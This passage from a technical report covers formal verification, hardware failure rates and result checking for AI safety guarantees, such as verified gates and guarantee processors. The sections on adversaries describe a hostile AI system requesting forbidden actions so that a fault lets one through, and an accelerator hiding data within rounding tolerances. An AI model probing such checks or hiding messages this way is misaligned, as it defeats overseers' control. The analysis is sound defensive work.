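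The researchers made this manageable by specifying a simpler core that executes its instructions in order. One part of the proof shows that each real core behaves like the simpler one, and the other shows that several simple cores sharing a memory follow the instruction set. The researchers designed the initial specifications, invariants and hardware, and the agents wrote most of the detailed proofs.

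The agents also found a mistake in one of the intermediate specifications, which didn't record whether a read was about to go to memory. They gave examples of forbidden behaviour that the specification allowed and proposed the right correction. A mistake at this level tends to be discovered because the layers on either side no longer fit together.

The agents had more difficulty with the top-level specification. When one agent added instructions that read and change memory in one indivisible step, its specification required each of their writes to come after all of that core's earlier writes. The hardware design can make such a write visible sooner, so a correct proof was impossible, and the researchers had to suggest a better rule. If the specification had been too permissive instead, the proof might have succeeded without anyone noticing the mistake.

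Lee and Kang's result has important limits. They replaced the memory system with an abstract specification and left out caches. They also left out register renaming and the ability to execute several instructions per step, both of which make commercial processors faster. A translator produces matching versions of the design for the proof and for the chip tools. The team tested the generated processor but did not prove the translation correct. They describe working with the agents but report no hours or costs, so readers can't tell how much time or money the agents saved.

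### What OpenAI's mathematics shows

OpenAI's release *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (6 October 2026) is further evidence about proof search. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, it contained 722 manuscripts on 372 families of results, including solutions to hundreds of open questions. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

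Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. Lean would reject a proof with a sign error, so such mistakes are mainly a danger in results without a formal proof.

Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who says people should treat claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until others can replicate them. This doubt about how the model found the results is reasonable, but it doesn't affect the validity of a proof that Lean has checked. People may also have done some of the formalisation. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* acknowledges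 that the company helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs for an earlier set of results.

If AI can prove new theorems in difficult areas of mathematics, it can probably handle many of the lemmas in a hardware proof, because they are often long and tedious rather than deep. Lee and Kang, for instance, describe most of the invariant linking their detailed core to its specification as trivial mappings between matching entries.

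But mathematicians agree on definitions like that of a prime number, and many people use the same definitions in Lean, so someone is likely to notice an error in one. A chip's specification is new, and perhaps only a few engineers will ever read it, so an omission like the one about resets in Viper's specification can easily go unnoticed.

Mathematicians can also set aside the problems that a model fails to solve. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, so it obtained roughly one family of results for every eleven. That is an impressive rate for open problems, but a chip proof can't leave out the lemmas that the model fails to prove, because one gap leaves the whole theorem unproved.

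### What certificates establish

Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq check every proof with a small core program. In *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025), a language-model agent writes Rocq proof commands that anyone can rerun. Most industrial hardware verification instead relies on model checkers and the SAT solvers inside them. These are large programs built for speed, and a bug in one could make it report a false assertion as proved. Some tools therefore produce a certificate that a simpler program can check.

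If a SAT solver finds an input on which two circuits differ, anyone can confirm the result by trying the input. If it reports that no such input exists, it has to supply a proof. In the DRAT format, this is a list of the clauses that the solver added or deleted, ending in a contradiction. Take these four clauses:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

The solver adds a fifth clause, "a". To check it, the checker supposes that a is false. Clause 1 then requires b to be true and clause 2 requires it to be false, so a must be true. But if a is true, clauses 3 and 4 also require b to be both true and false, so no values satisfy all four clauses. DRAT also permits some clauses that don't follow from the earlier ones, provided that adding them can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

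In the LRAT format, each step also lists the numbers of the clauses it uses, which here are 1 and 2 for the first step and 3, 4 and 5 for the second. The checker no longer has to search for these clauses, so it can be simple enough to have its own machine-checked correctness proof.

A SAT certificate applies to only one formula, so if the model checker translated the chip into the wrong formula, the certificate can be valid even though the conclusion about the chip is false. *Stratified Certification for k-Induction* (2022) partly addresses this problem. The model checker supplies a second circuit, called a witness circuit, which allows every behavior of the original and perhaps more, and which contains an invariant. Six SAT checks and one quick structural check are enough to confirm the result. Three of the SAT checks establish that the invariant is true at the start, that every step preserves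 it, and that it implies the property being verified.

*Certifying Phase Abstraction* (2024) extends such certificates to model checkers that simplify the circuit first. *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026) reports that the annual competition for hardware model checkers requires participants to produce witnesses, which are then validated. These certificates apply to the simple circuit formats research tools use, so people still have to trust the translation from Verilog.

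When an assertion fails, Cadence's Jasper, the commercial model checker that FVEval and AssertionBench used to check assertions, gives the engineer a counterexample to replay in a simulator. But when an assertion passes, commercial tools normally report only that they proved it, without a certificate that an outsider could check. Vendors may have their tools audited for use in safety-critical products, but an audit doesn't show that any particular proof is correct.

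A bug in the model checker matters more if a language model gets credit for every proved assertion. Engineers might rarely trigger the bug by accident, but an agent that makes thousands of attempts could trigger it much more often and keep the false results.

### Will cheap proofs be enough?

Optimists can point to rapid progress. In mid-2024, GPT-4o matched an expert's assertion less than half the time, and two years later agents wrote most of Lee and Kang's proof of a multicore processor. This comparison is rough, because Lee and Kang's project is not a benchmark. Lee and Kang expect adding caches to be straightforward, because other researchers have already done much of that work. They also expect the main invariants to still hold when they let a core execute several instructions per step, since one step of the faster core would correspond to several steps of the present one. Kumar and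 colleagues think AI will become faster, cheaper and more widespread in a way that resembles Moore's law, and that Saarthi is a step towards "domain-specific general intelligence" for verification.

Pinckney and colleagues were more doubtful in their 2025 CVDP paper, where they thought language models needed significant advances before companies could rely on them for complex, real-world hardware. They noted that models have few public examples of RTL to learn from and that companies keep much of their design knowledge secret. Better models may overcome the shortage of examples, but no model can infer an unwritten requirement that only the designers know.

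AI can still help people find mistakes in a specification. For example, an agent could plant deliberate errors in a design, such as changing a limit from 100 to 101, and see whether any assertion fails. If none does, the assertions are too weak. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) describes work that uses this method, called mutation testing, to judge invariants written by language models. But mutation testing can reveal only the kinds of error that a person or agent thinks to plant.

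The money saved by automating proof depends on how much of the work is proof. Preparation took almost half of the Morello team's time. If AI had done the main proof for free but none of the preparation, the total cost would have fallen by only about half. If AI had also helped with the preparation, the saving could have been much larger.

The length of the specification also matters, because people have to read it no matter how easy the proof becomes to produce. Lau's basic isolation proof needed a specification of only 280 lines, which a careful engineer could review in a few days. The specification of FlexASR, a small accelerator by commercial standards, has 5,600 lines. Making proofs easier to produce should therefore help most with parts that have simple requirements, such as a gate, a compute counter or the check on updates to a guarantee processor.

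Agents could redo the proofs for each yearly generation of a commercial GPU much faster than people can. But engineers would still have to supply the missing specification and check that it requires the right behaviour.

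## Combining proofs with hardware failure rates

A proof can show that a gate never sends the motor a number above 100 as long as the gate's chip works as specified, but real chips sometimes fail. To judge the whole gate, engineers have to combine the proof with a measured or estimated failure rate for the chip. The calculation is simple, and it gives a strong reason to make a safety guarantee depend on as few devices as possible.

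### An upper limit on the risk

Choose a period, such as a year. Let V mean that the machine violates the safety property at some point in that period, and let A mean that all the proof's assumptions hold throughout it. Every violation happens either with A true or with A false, so

P(V) = P(V and A) + P(V and not A) ≤ P(V | A) + P(not A)

where P(V | A) is the chance of a violation given that the assumptions hold. An ordinary correctness proof makes this zero, which leaves only the chance that an assumption fails. Some proofs establish a small probability instead, such as 1%, and that figure then goes into the sum.

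A proof usually has several assumptions, A₁ to Aₙ, and

P(not A) ≤ P(not A₁) + P(not A₂) + … + P(not Aₙ)

The chance of a violation is at most the sum of the chances of the failures that could cause it, even if one failure makes another more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a gate is used for a year, with a 0.1% chance that its chip makes an error, a 0.5% chance that the design tools altered the proved circuit, and a 2% chance that the accelerator has a second route to the motor. The chance of a violation is then at most 2.6%. A perfect chip would reduce this bound only to 2.5%, so the designers should look for the second route first.

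The actual risk may be well below the limit, because many faults, such as one that makes the gate block every command, don't lead to a violation.

### How small errors accumulate

The footnote in which Dalrymple and colleagues allow for errors in the world model uses a related calculation. Suppose that a proof covers n steps and that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. They conclude that the system will satisfy its specification with probability at least

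(1 − ε)ⁿ

The footnote isn't about hardware, but the formula extends to it naturally. Let a step be one clock cycle, and let ε be the chance that the processor departs from its specification in that cycle. If ε is one in a billion and the processor runs for a billion cycles, the guarantee is only

(1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹) ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%

A 1 GHz processor executes a billion cycles per second, so a seemingly tiny error rate per cycle would make the guarantee nearly worthless almost immediately.

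Real chips are far better than that. Engineers usually give their failure rates in FIT (failures in time), the expected number of failures in a billion device-hours. A rate of 100 FIT is 10⁻⁷ per hour, and a 1 GHz chip completes 3.6 × 10¹² cycles in an hour, so

ε = 10⁻⁷ / (3.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻²⁰

The formula requires ε to limit the chance of an error at each step, given that none has happened yet. Suppose a device makes exactly one error, at a random point, in every billion steps. The chance of an error at any particular step is one in a billion, but a billion-step run is certain to contain one. Without the condition, the strongest guarantee is that the chance of success is at least 1 − nε, which is zero here. Errors can also cluster in a few bad periods or devices, in which case an error-free run is more likely than the formula indicates.

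### One checker or 100,000 accelerators

Suppose every chip in a data centre makes undetected errors at 100 FIT. Both this rate and the assumption that all the chips are equally reliable are invented. The table compares two guarantees over a training run of 100 days (2,400 hours). One needs 100,000 accelerators to work correctly, and the other needs only a single checker to do so.

| | 100,000 accelerators | One checker |
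|---|---|---|
| Combined error rate | 10,000,000 FIT | 100 FIT |
| Average time between errors | 100 hours | 10,000,000 hours, or about 1,140 years |
| Expected errors in 100 days | 24 | 0.00024 |
| Chance of no errors in 100 days | about 4 in 100 billion | 99.976% |

No realistic improvement in the accelerators would close this gap. Even if they were 100 times as reliable as the checker, they would make an error about every 14 months, on average. It is much easier to design the system so their errors can't break the guarantee, for instance by having the checker examine the proofs they find or the commands they issue.

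A small trusted device loses this advantage if the design needs one for every accelerator. With 100,000 guarantee processors at 100 FIT each, an error again occurs every 100 hours. How much that matters depends on the claim. One dead counter lowers the measured total for a training run by about one part in 100,000. A compute limit with a 1% margin could therefore tolerate hundreds of dead counters, but protecting a model's weights allows no such margin.

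### Measured rates of silent errors

Silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error, is the most important kind of failure here. A crash stops the work and is noticed, but a silent error can pass through a gate or into a model's weights undetected.

Large data centres began reporting the problem publicly in 2021. In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021) tested hundreds of thousands of Facebook's machines and found hundreds of processors that silently gave wrong results. In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) reported a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines at Google. Meta (2025) puts the current rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for soft errors, in which radiation flips a bit in an undamaged chip. It attributes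 the current rate to the denser silicon in accelerators.

These figures are shares of devices, not hourly rates, so nobody can convert them into FIT without knowing how long the devices ran. Llama 3's training run allows a rough conversion. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, note that Meta attributed six of its 466 interruptions to silent data corruption. For about 16,000 GPUs over 54 days, that is

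6 / (16,000 × 54 × 24 hours) ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 290 FIT

The hypothetical rate of 100 FIT is therefore not absurd for an accelerator. But the 290 FIT figure includes only detected corruption, so the true rate could be much higher. Google estimated that silent corruption affected its Gemini training every week or two.

These errors were unevenly spread in a later Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) list 37 interruptions from numerical problems or silent corruption, all of which they traced to seven servers. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Finding the cause of such problems took several hours to several days.

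They also estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs will have some kind of failure every 18 minutes. The smaller run had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server holds eight GPUs, that rate would mean an interruption every 50 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, so a rate measured on one cluster may be a poor estimate for another.

Errors cluster in defective devices, which changes the calculation for a single checker. If one device in 1,000 is defective, a randomly chosen checker has a 0.1% chance of being defective, about four times the 0.024% chance of an error shown for it in the table. A defective checker might make errors every day instead of once in 1,140 years. But a single checker is easy to test. Its owner can run it for weeks beside a second machine and compare every result. The owner can also repeat the test regularly, which is useful because some devices start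 to fail only after months of use. Meta's slowest routine test, by comparison, reaches each machine only every 45 to 60 days.

### What the errors do to a model

Ma and colleagues studied the damage on 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent corruption. They trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one, using a compiler that makes healthy machines produce identical results, so every difference came from the fault. On the worst machine, 2.9% of the values from one type of calculation were wrong. Three of the machines showed no errors in that experiment. Errors came in bursts, separated by long periods without any.

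The errors usually had little effect on the direction of training. In the worst step on the worst machine, the error was about 5% of the size of the correct update. The training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its data, stayed close to normal, but the weights drifted from those on the healthy machine. On some machines, fine-tuning produced spikes in the loss, and in a few cases these ruined the model.

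Two later studies injected faults deliberately. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found similar spikes and lasting drift in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Detecting suspicious updates and recomputing the latest step could limit the damage. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of a fault while the model is making its predictions depends heavily on where the fault occurs. Faults in the calculations that determine which earlier words the model attends to caused persistent deviations. Protecting the most vulnerable calculations added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time. These are small models, and injected faults may not behave like natural ones.

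Corruption during training may not matter for a proof about a finished network, because the proof covers the weights that training produced, whether or not a fault affected them. Corruption after the proof is more dangerous because the chip may run different weights or calculate different outputs from those in the theorem. Meta warns that such errors in a deployed model can affect thousands of users and bypass privacy or integrity rules.

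### Targets in functional safety

Industries that depend on electronic safety systems already set numerical limits on dangerous failures. IEC 61508 is the general international standard, and ISO 26262 adapts it for road vehicles. Each standard has several levels, with the strictest for the most serious hazards. The limits below apply to systems that operate continuously.

| Target | Dangerous failures per hour, at most | FIT |
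|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 |
| IEC 61508, SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 |
| IEC 61508, SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 100 |
| IEC 61508, SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 10 |
| ISO 26262, ASIL B and C | 10⁻⁷ | 100 |
| ISO 26262, ASIL D | 10⁻⁸ | 10 |
| Aviation, each catastrophic failure condition | 10⁻⁹ | 1 |

The two standards apply these limits to random hardware failures and deal with design errors separately, through requirements for how engineers develop and check the system. A formal proof and a failure rate would therefore cover different parts of the same assessment, and a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on the other.

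Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain where the aviation figure comes from. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10⁷ hours in total. If there are ten critical systems with ten potentially catastrophic failures each, then each failure has to be rarer than

1 / (10⁷ × 100) = 10⁻⁹ per hour

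for the fleet to expect no more than one catastrophe in its lifetime. The same reasoning sets a harder target for guarantee processors. If 100,000 of them run for five years, they accumulate about 4.4 × 10⁹ hours. If a single failure anywhere would be unacceptable, each processor needs a rate below about 0.23 FIT, even with only one way to fail.

### Why testing can't establish the lowest rates

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argue that no practical amount of testing can confirm rates this low for software. Take a system that should fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure, μ, is about 10¹⁰ hours. Testing n copies until r failures have occurred takes, on average,

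μ × r / n hours

Observing one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies. A single failure gives very weak statistical evidence, so a proper test would take longer.

Fixing bugs and extrapolating from the improvement doesn't help much. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the error records of six programs and calculated how long it would take to find the last bug that had to be fixed to reach the target. The results ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. They identify an exception for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. The circuit that checks updates to a guarantee processor might qualify if the test inputs resemble the real ones.

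Physical failure rates are easier to measure because chipmakers produce so many identical devices. A fleet of 100,000 checkers with a rate of 1 FIT would produce about one error every 14 months, so several years of operation could give a usable estimate, as long as something else checks their outputs. A design error, however, is present in every copy. The fleet may run for years without receiving the input that triggers it, and then all 100,000 devices can fail on that input.

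Ashmore (2014) is more optimistic, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. This is compatible with Butler and Finelli's main point, which concerns the very lowest failure rates. For design errors that cause failures this rarely, a proof is attractive because it covers the rare inputs without anyone having to wait for them to occur.

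### A reliable system paired with a possibly perfect one

A proof can be mistaken, so the calculation also has to include that possibility. Littlewood and Rushby studied systems with two channels, A and B, either of which can put the system into a safe state. Channel A is complex and fails occasionally. Channel B is so simple and so carefully verified that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never have a critical failure however long it runs.

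The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The backup was much simpler, used no software and could also shut down the reactor.

Let p_A be the chance that A fails on a randomly selected demand, and p_B the chance that B is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the cautious assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Then

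P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

Multiplying the failure probabilities of two channels that both fail occasionally is normally a mistake. If each fails on one demand in 1,000, they will usually fail together more often than one time in a million, because some demands are difficult for both. Multiplying p_A and p_B is valid here because B's imperfection is a fact about B as a whole and doesn't depend on the demand. Once p_A and p_B are known, learning that B is imperfect doesn't change the probability that A will fail on a given demand.

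In practice, assessors don't know the two values, and their beliefs about them may be linked. If A fails in a test, they might suspect that the designers misunderstood the requirements, which would also make them doubt B. Littlewood and Rushby handle this with a third number, C, the probability of a fault common to both channels. They assume that such a fault makes the system certain to fail, which gives

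P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

where P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates if there is no common fault. The formula requires C to absorb all the dependence between their beliefs. With C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻², the limit is

10⁻⁵ + (1 − 10⁻⁵) × 10⁻³ × 10⁻² ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵

or about one failure in 50,000 demands. Better channels would improve this only slightly. Even if P_A and P_B were both 10⁻⁴, the limit would still be just over 10⁻⁵, because the doubt about common faults would remain.

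An alternative approach avoids estimating C. Someone who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. This bound is tighter, but it leaves a 15% chance of being wrong. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* later extended the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect", where dependence between beliefs about the two channels is still a difficulty.

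An AI system behind a verified gate resembles another arrangement that Littlewood and Rushby analyse, in which a simple monitor watches a complex system. If the complex system breaks a safety rule at a rate F, the monitor is imperfect with probability P_B, and parts that the two share cause failures at a rate M, then

rate of undetected violations ≤ M + F × P_B

Littlewood and Rushby ignore hardware failures for simplicity, but the gate's own failure rate can go into the sum as another term. Suppose that an AI system accidentally requests a speed above 100 once every 1,000 hours, that P_B is 10⁻³, that the gate's hardware fails at 100 FIT, and that the two share nothing. These invented figures give

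10⁻³ × 10⁻³ + 10⁻⁷ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

or about one violation in a century. The possible flaw in the gate's design accounts for ten times as much of the risk as its hardware.

### A flawed proof and a failed device

Littlewood and Rushby distinguish perfection from having a valid proof, because a proof can be valid for the wrong specification. In 1997, a monitor on an American Airlines Airbus treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft had stalled and was in fact rolling that fast. The monitor followed its specification and triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' instrument displays. P_B therefore has to include doubts about the specification as well as the proof and the tools. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible.

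Such a number describes how confident people are, whereas a failure rate describes how often something fails. The chance that a device at 100 FIT has failed grows every hour. A proof is either sound or flawed from the start and stays that way, so only new evidence can change the estimate. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes using operating experience with similar earlier systems as evidence. That will be hard for the first AI gates, which have few predecessors.

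The two kinds of doubt can go into the same sum. If there is a 0.1% chance that the checker's design is flawed despite its proof, and its hardware fails at 100 FIT, the limit for a 100-day run is

0.1% + 0.024% = 0.124%

The hardware's share grows with time and catches up with the other after 10,000 hours, or about 14 months.

Independent manufacturing defects and shared design flaws behave very differently across many devices. If 100,000 guarantee processors each have an independent 0.1% chance of a manufacturing defect, about 100 will be defective, and at least one almost certainly will be. If there is instead a 0.1% chance of a flaw in their common design, the expected number of defective processors is still 100, but either none or all 100,000 will be defective. A compute limit can tolerate 100 scattered defects much more easily than a flaw in every processor's counter. Scattered defects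 are worse for protecting a model's weights, because they make a leak somewhere far more likely.

### An adversary doesn't choose at random

All these probabilities assume that faults and inputs arise without anyone selecting them. Littlewood and Rushby's p_A, for example, is the chance of failure on a randomly selected demand. An adversary looks for the demands that cause failures. If a hostile AI system deliberately requests forbidden speeds, P_A is effectively 1, and the formula becomes

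C + (1 − C) × P_B ≈ 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻² ≈ 1%

This is 500 times the earlier limit. The AI system's good record in ordinary use no longer supports the guarantee, which now depends almost entirely on the gate.

Inputs chosen by an adversary are a greater problem for testing than for proof. Suppose a comparison circuit gives the wrong answer for just one 32-bit number. A random input has about one chance in 4.3 billion of being that number, so tests will probably miss it, but an adversary that knows the number can use it every time. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about testing AI systems, where an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. A proof of correctness covers every input, so no valid one could exist for this circuit. The proof or its specification could still be flawed, but P_B already includes that chance.

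An adversary can exploit random hardware faults without causing them. It can't control when a cosmic ray hits the gate, but it can request a speed of 200 continuously, so that the first suitable fault lets the request through. Designers therefore shouldn't lower their risk estimate by assuming that a fault will probably occur when no forbidden request is waiting. The full rate of 100 FIT, or one error in 1,140 years, is still a valid limit in this case and provides good protection.

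Neither reply works if the adversary can induce faults, for instance with a Rowhammer attack, because the measured failure rates then no longer apply. Engineers could add a term for the probability of a successful attack, but they have little data to base it on, and past attacks are a poor guide to what a more capable attacker could do. Two competent assessors might disagree about this term by a factor of 1,000, and it could outweigh every measured term in the sum.

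It's more honest to replace that term with a stated condition, for example that the risk over 100 days is at most 0.124% if nobody induces faults. The condition then has to be supported by evidence about physical protection and access. The percentage is useful to someone worried mainly about accidents, but someone who expects a superhuman attacker will learn little from it because they doubt the condition.

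## Checking results instead of trusting the hardware

In result checking, an operator runs the work on an unverified accelerator and tests each answer before using it. The test can catch a wrong answer whether it came from a design error, a worn-out transistor or sabotage. It doesn't depend on failure rates, which mean little once someone can cause faults on purpose, and nobody has to redo a proof for the next generation of chips. The approach makes sense only for problems whose answers are easier to check than to find, such as matrix multiplication, the main work of an accelerator.

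### Program checkers and certificates

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, gave the idea a precise form. Suppose a program P is meant to compute a function f. A program checker for f receives an input x, may run P on x and on other inputs, and then accepts or rejects. It has to meet two conditions:

- If P is correct on every input, the checker accepts with high probability.
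- If P(x) ≠ f(x), the checker rejects with high probability.

If P is right about x but wrong about some other input, the checker may give either verdict. The checker's own work must also take much less time than computing f, so it can't be a second copy of P.

A certifying algorithm makes checking easier by returning evidence along with its answer. For example, a program might report that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21, and add that

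7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21

The checker confirms that this equation holds and that 21 divides both numbers. Any other common divisor must also divide the left-hand side, so it divides 21 and can't be larger. The certificates that SAT solvers produce work the same way.

### Freivalds' algorithm

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a fast way to check a matrix product. Suppose an accelerator receives two n × n matrices, A and B, and returns a matrix C that is supposed to equal AB. The checker does the following:

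1. It chooses a vector r of n entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. It computes Br, then A(Br), and separately Cr.
3. It accepts if A(Br) = Cr and rejects otherwise.

A correct product always passes. To see how often a wrong one does, let D = AB − C, and suppose that the entry of D in row j and column k is not zero. A wrong product passes only if Dr is zero in every row. Row j of Dr is

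D_jk × r_k + (terms that don't depend on r_k)

Changing r_k from 0 to 1 changes this sum by D_jk, whatever the other entries of r are. The sum can't be zero for both values of r_k, so the checker accepts a wrong product with probability at most 1/2.

The chance of missing an error sometimes reaches the limit of 1/2. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic Exponent* (2026) gives an example in which the first row of D is (1, −1) and the second is zero. The test misses the error with the vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1) and catches it with (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each repetition with a new random vector halves the chance of missing the error, so after 20 rounds it is below one in a million.

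For n = 8,192, multiplying the matrices in the ordinary way takes about

2 × 8,192³ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² operations

while one round of checking needs three matrix-vector products, or

3 × 2 × 8,192² ≈ 4 × 10⁸ operations

That is about 2,700 times fewer. Twenty rounds still take about 137 times fewer operations than the multiplication.

The saving in time is smaller if the same kind of chip does both jobs. An accelerator uses each number many times in a matrix multiplication but only once in a matrix-vector product, so it spends most of the check waiting for memory. For example, a chip roughly like an H100 working on 16-bit numbers does 10¹⁵ operations per second and reads 3 × 10¹² bytes per second. The multiplication takes at least 1.1 milliseconds, and reading the three matrices once takes 0.13 milliseconds, so the check is only about eight times faster. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) measured the same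 effect on three kinds of chip. The check took less time relative to the multiplication as the matrices grew, but on faster chips the matrices had to be larger for the check to be worthwhile.

A small verified processor would be too slow to check every product. At 10⁸ operations per second, it would need four seconds to check a product that the accelerator computes in about a millisecond, so it could check only about one in 3,700. Checking them all would require a trusted processor that does at least 3.7 × 10¹¹ operations per second for each accelerator, which is much faster than any processor with a complete correctness proof.

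The checker must also keep the random vector r secret until C is final, because an accelerator that had r in advance could return a wrong C for which Dr is zero. The random number generator therefore belongs to the trusted computing base. Avoiding randomness is hard, because the 2026 paper on deterministic verification found that, for large matrices, checking a product with certainty takes essentially as many operations as computing it. The rest of the system also has to use the same C that passed the test. In *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026), the system freezes the result before choosing the random vector, and later steps read only the frozen copy.

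### Rounding and tolerances

With floating-point numbers, a correct product usually fails the exact test. A(Br) and Cr involve different additions in a different order, so rounding makes them differ slightly. The checker has to accept differences below some threshold, which someone has to choose.

*Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) sets the tolerance at three times the typical difference measured for correct products on a particular device. For 16-bit numbers, this gave a tolerance of 6.06 × 10⁻⁴. A corrupted product with a difference of 2.01 × 10⁻³ failed clearly, but a similar error a quarter of that size would probably have passed. The usual guarantee therefore covers only errors large enough to exceed the tolerance. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017) replaces the zeros and ones in r with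 random numbers from a bell curve. This makes the chance of missing an error much lower than 1/2, but the exact chance depends on the fault and on the precision of the arithmetic.

Tolerances are reasonable for accidental faults, since tiny errors rarely matter in an ordinary network, but a hostile accelerator can misuse them. If the tolerance lets it choose the last bit of every entry, it can hide 67 million bits, or about 8 megabytes, in one product of this size. It could also push a network built to exploit rounding, like those Szász and colleagues made, towards a different answer.

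Whole-number arithmetic, as in the minimal matrix engine, leaves only one right answer and so removes this freedom.

### Slalom and its successors

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) splits a neural network's computation between a trusted program, running in Intel's SGX trusted execution environment, and an untrusted graphics card in the same machine. The card does all the matrix multiplications and other linear steps. The trusted program checks the card's results with Freivalds' algorithm and does the remaining steps itself, which make up about 1.5% of the work in VGG16, an image-recognition network.

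Slalom multiplies each weight and input by 2⁸ and rounds it to a whole number, which reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. It then works with remainders after division by the prime 16,777,213. The random entries come from about a million possible values instead of two, so one round has about a one-in-a-million chance of missing an error. With two rounds per layer, the chance that a wrong result from the card goes undetected in a 50-layer network is less than one in 22 billion.

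Checking a single input needs one more idea. A layer multiplies an input vector x by a weight matrix W to get y. A direct use of Freivalds' algorithm would compute Ws for a random vector s, which takes as much work as computing y. But the weights don't change between inputs, so the trusted program can compute Ws once, keep it and s secret, and afterwards check only that

y · s = x · (Ws)

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces 16.8 million multiplications with 8,192.

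Slalom ran 6 to 20 times faster than a version that did everything inside SGX. But Tramèr and Boneh estimated that the graphics card alone, with no checks, was at least 50 times faster than that version. They also assumed that SGX was secure, though researchers had already extracted secrets from it through side channels, and an attacker who learned s could return wrong results that pass the check. Training remained an open problem, partly because the weights change at every step, so Ws would have to be recomputed each time.

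*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) needs no secret state and works with much larger models. It lets a laptop or desktop use an open model that a distant server runs, and it saves work by checking only a few random entries of each encoded result. The encoding is an error-correcting code, which turns a result with one wrong entry into a longer list with many wrong entries, so a small sample is likely to include one. Without the code, checking 100 entries of a result with 8,192 would miss a single wrong entry almost 99% of the time. The method needs a table for each weight matrix, but the tables are public and anyone can verify them.

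The server does almost no extra work, while the client does the nonlinear steps itself. With Llama 4, a 400-billion-parameter model that neither client could run alone, the laptop produced 7 to 15 checked tokens (words or parts of words) per second and the desktop 24 to 33. Converting the model to whole numbers raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by about 0.2%. The user has to trust only their own device, because a wrong answer has a negligible probability of passing the check even if the server's accelerators are faulty or malicious.

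### Checksums inside the multiplication

Algorithm-based fault tolerance, which Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham introduced in 1984, adds checksums to the matrices before the accelerator multiplies them. Take the product

| 1 2 | × | 5 6 | = | 19 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3 4** | | **7 8** | | **43 50** |

The columns of the first matrix add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying the row (4, 6) by the second matrix gives (62, 72), which must equal the column sums of the product. The same method gives 41 and 93 for the row sums. If a fault changes the 50 in the product to 58, the second column sum and the second row sum are both 8 too high. The wrong entry is therefore in the second row and second column, and subtracting 8 corrects it.

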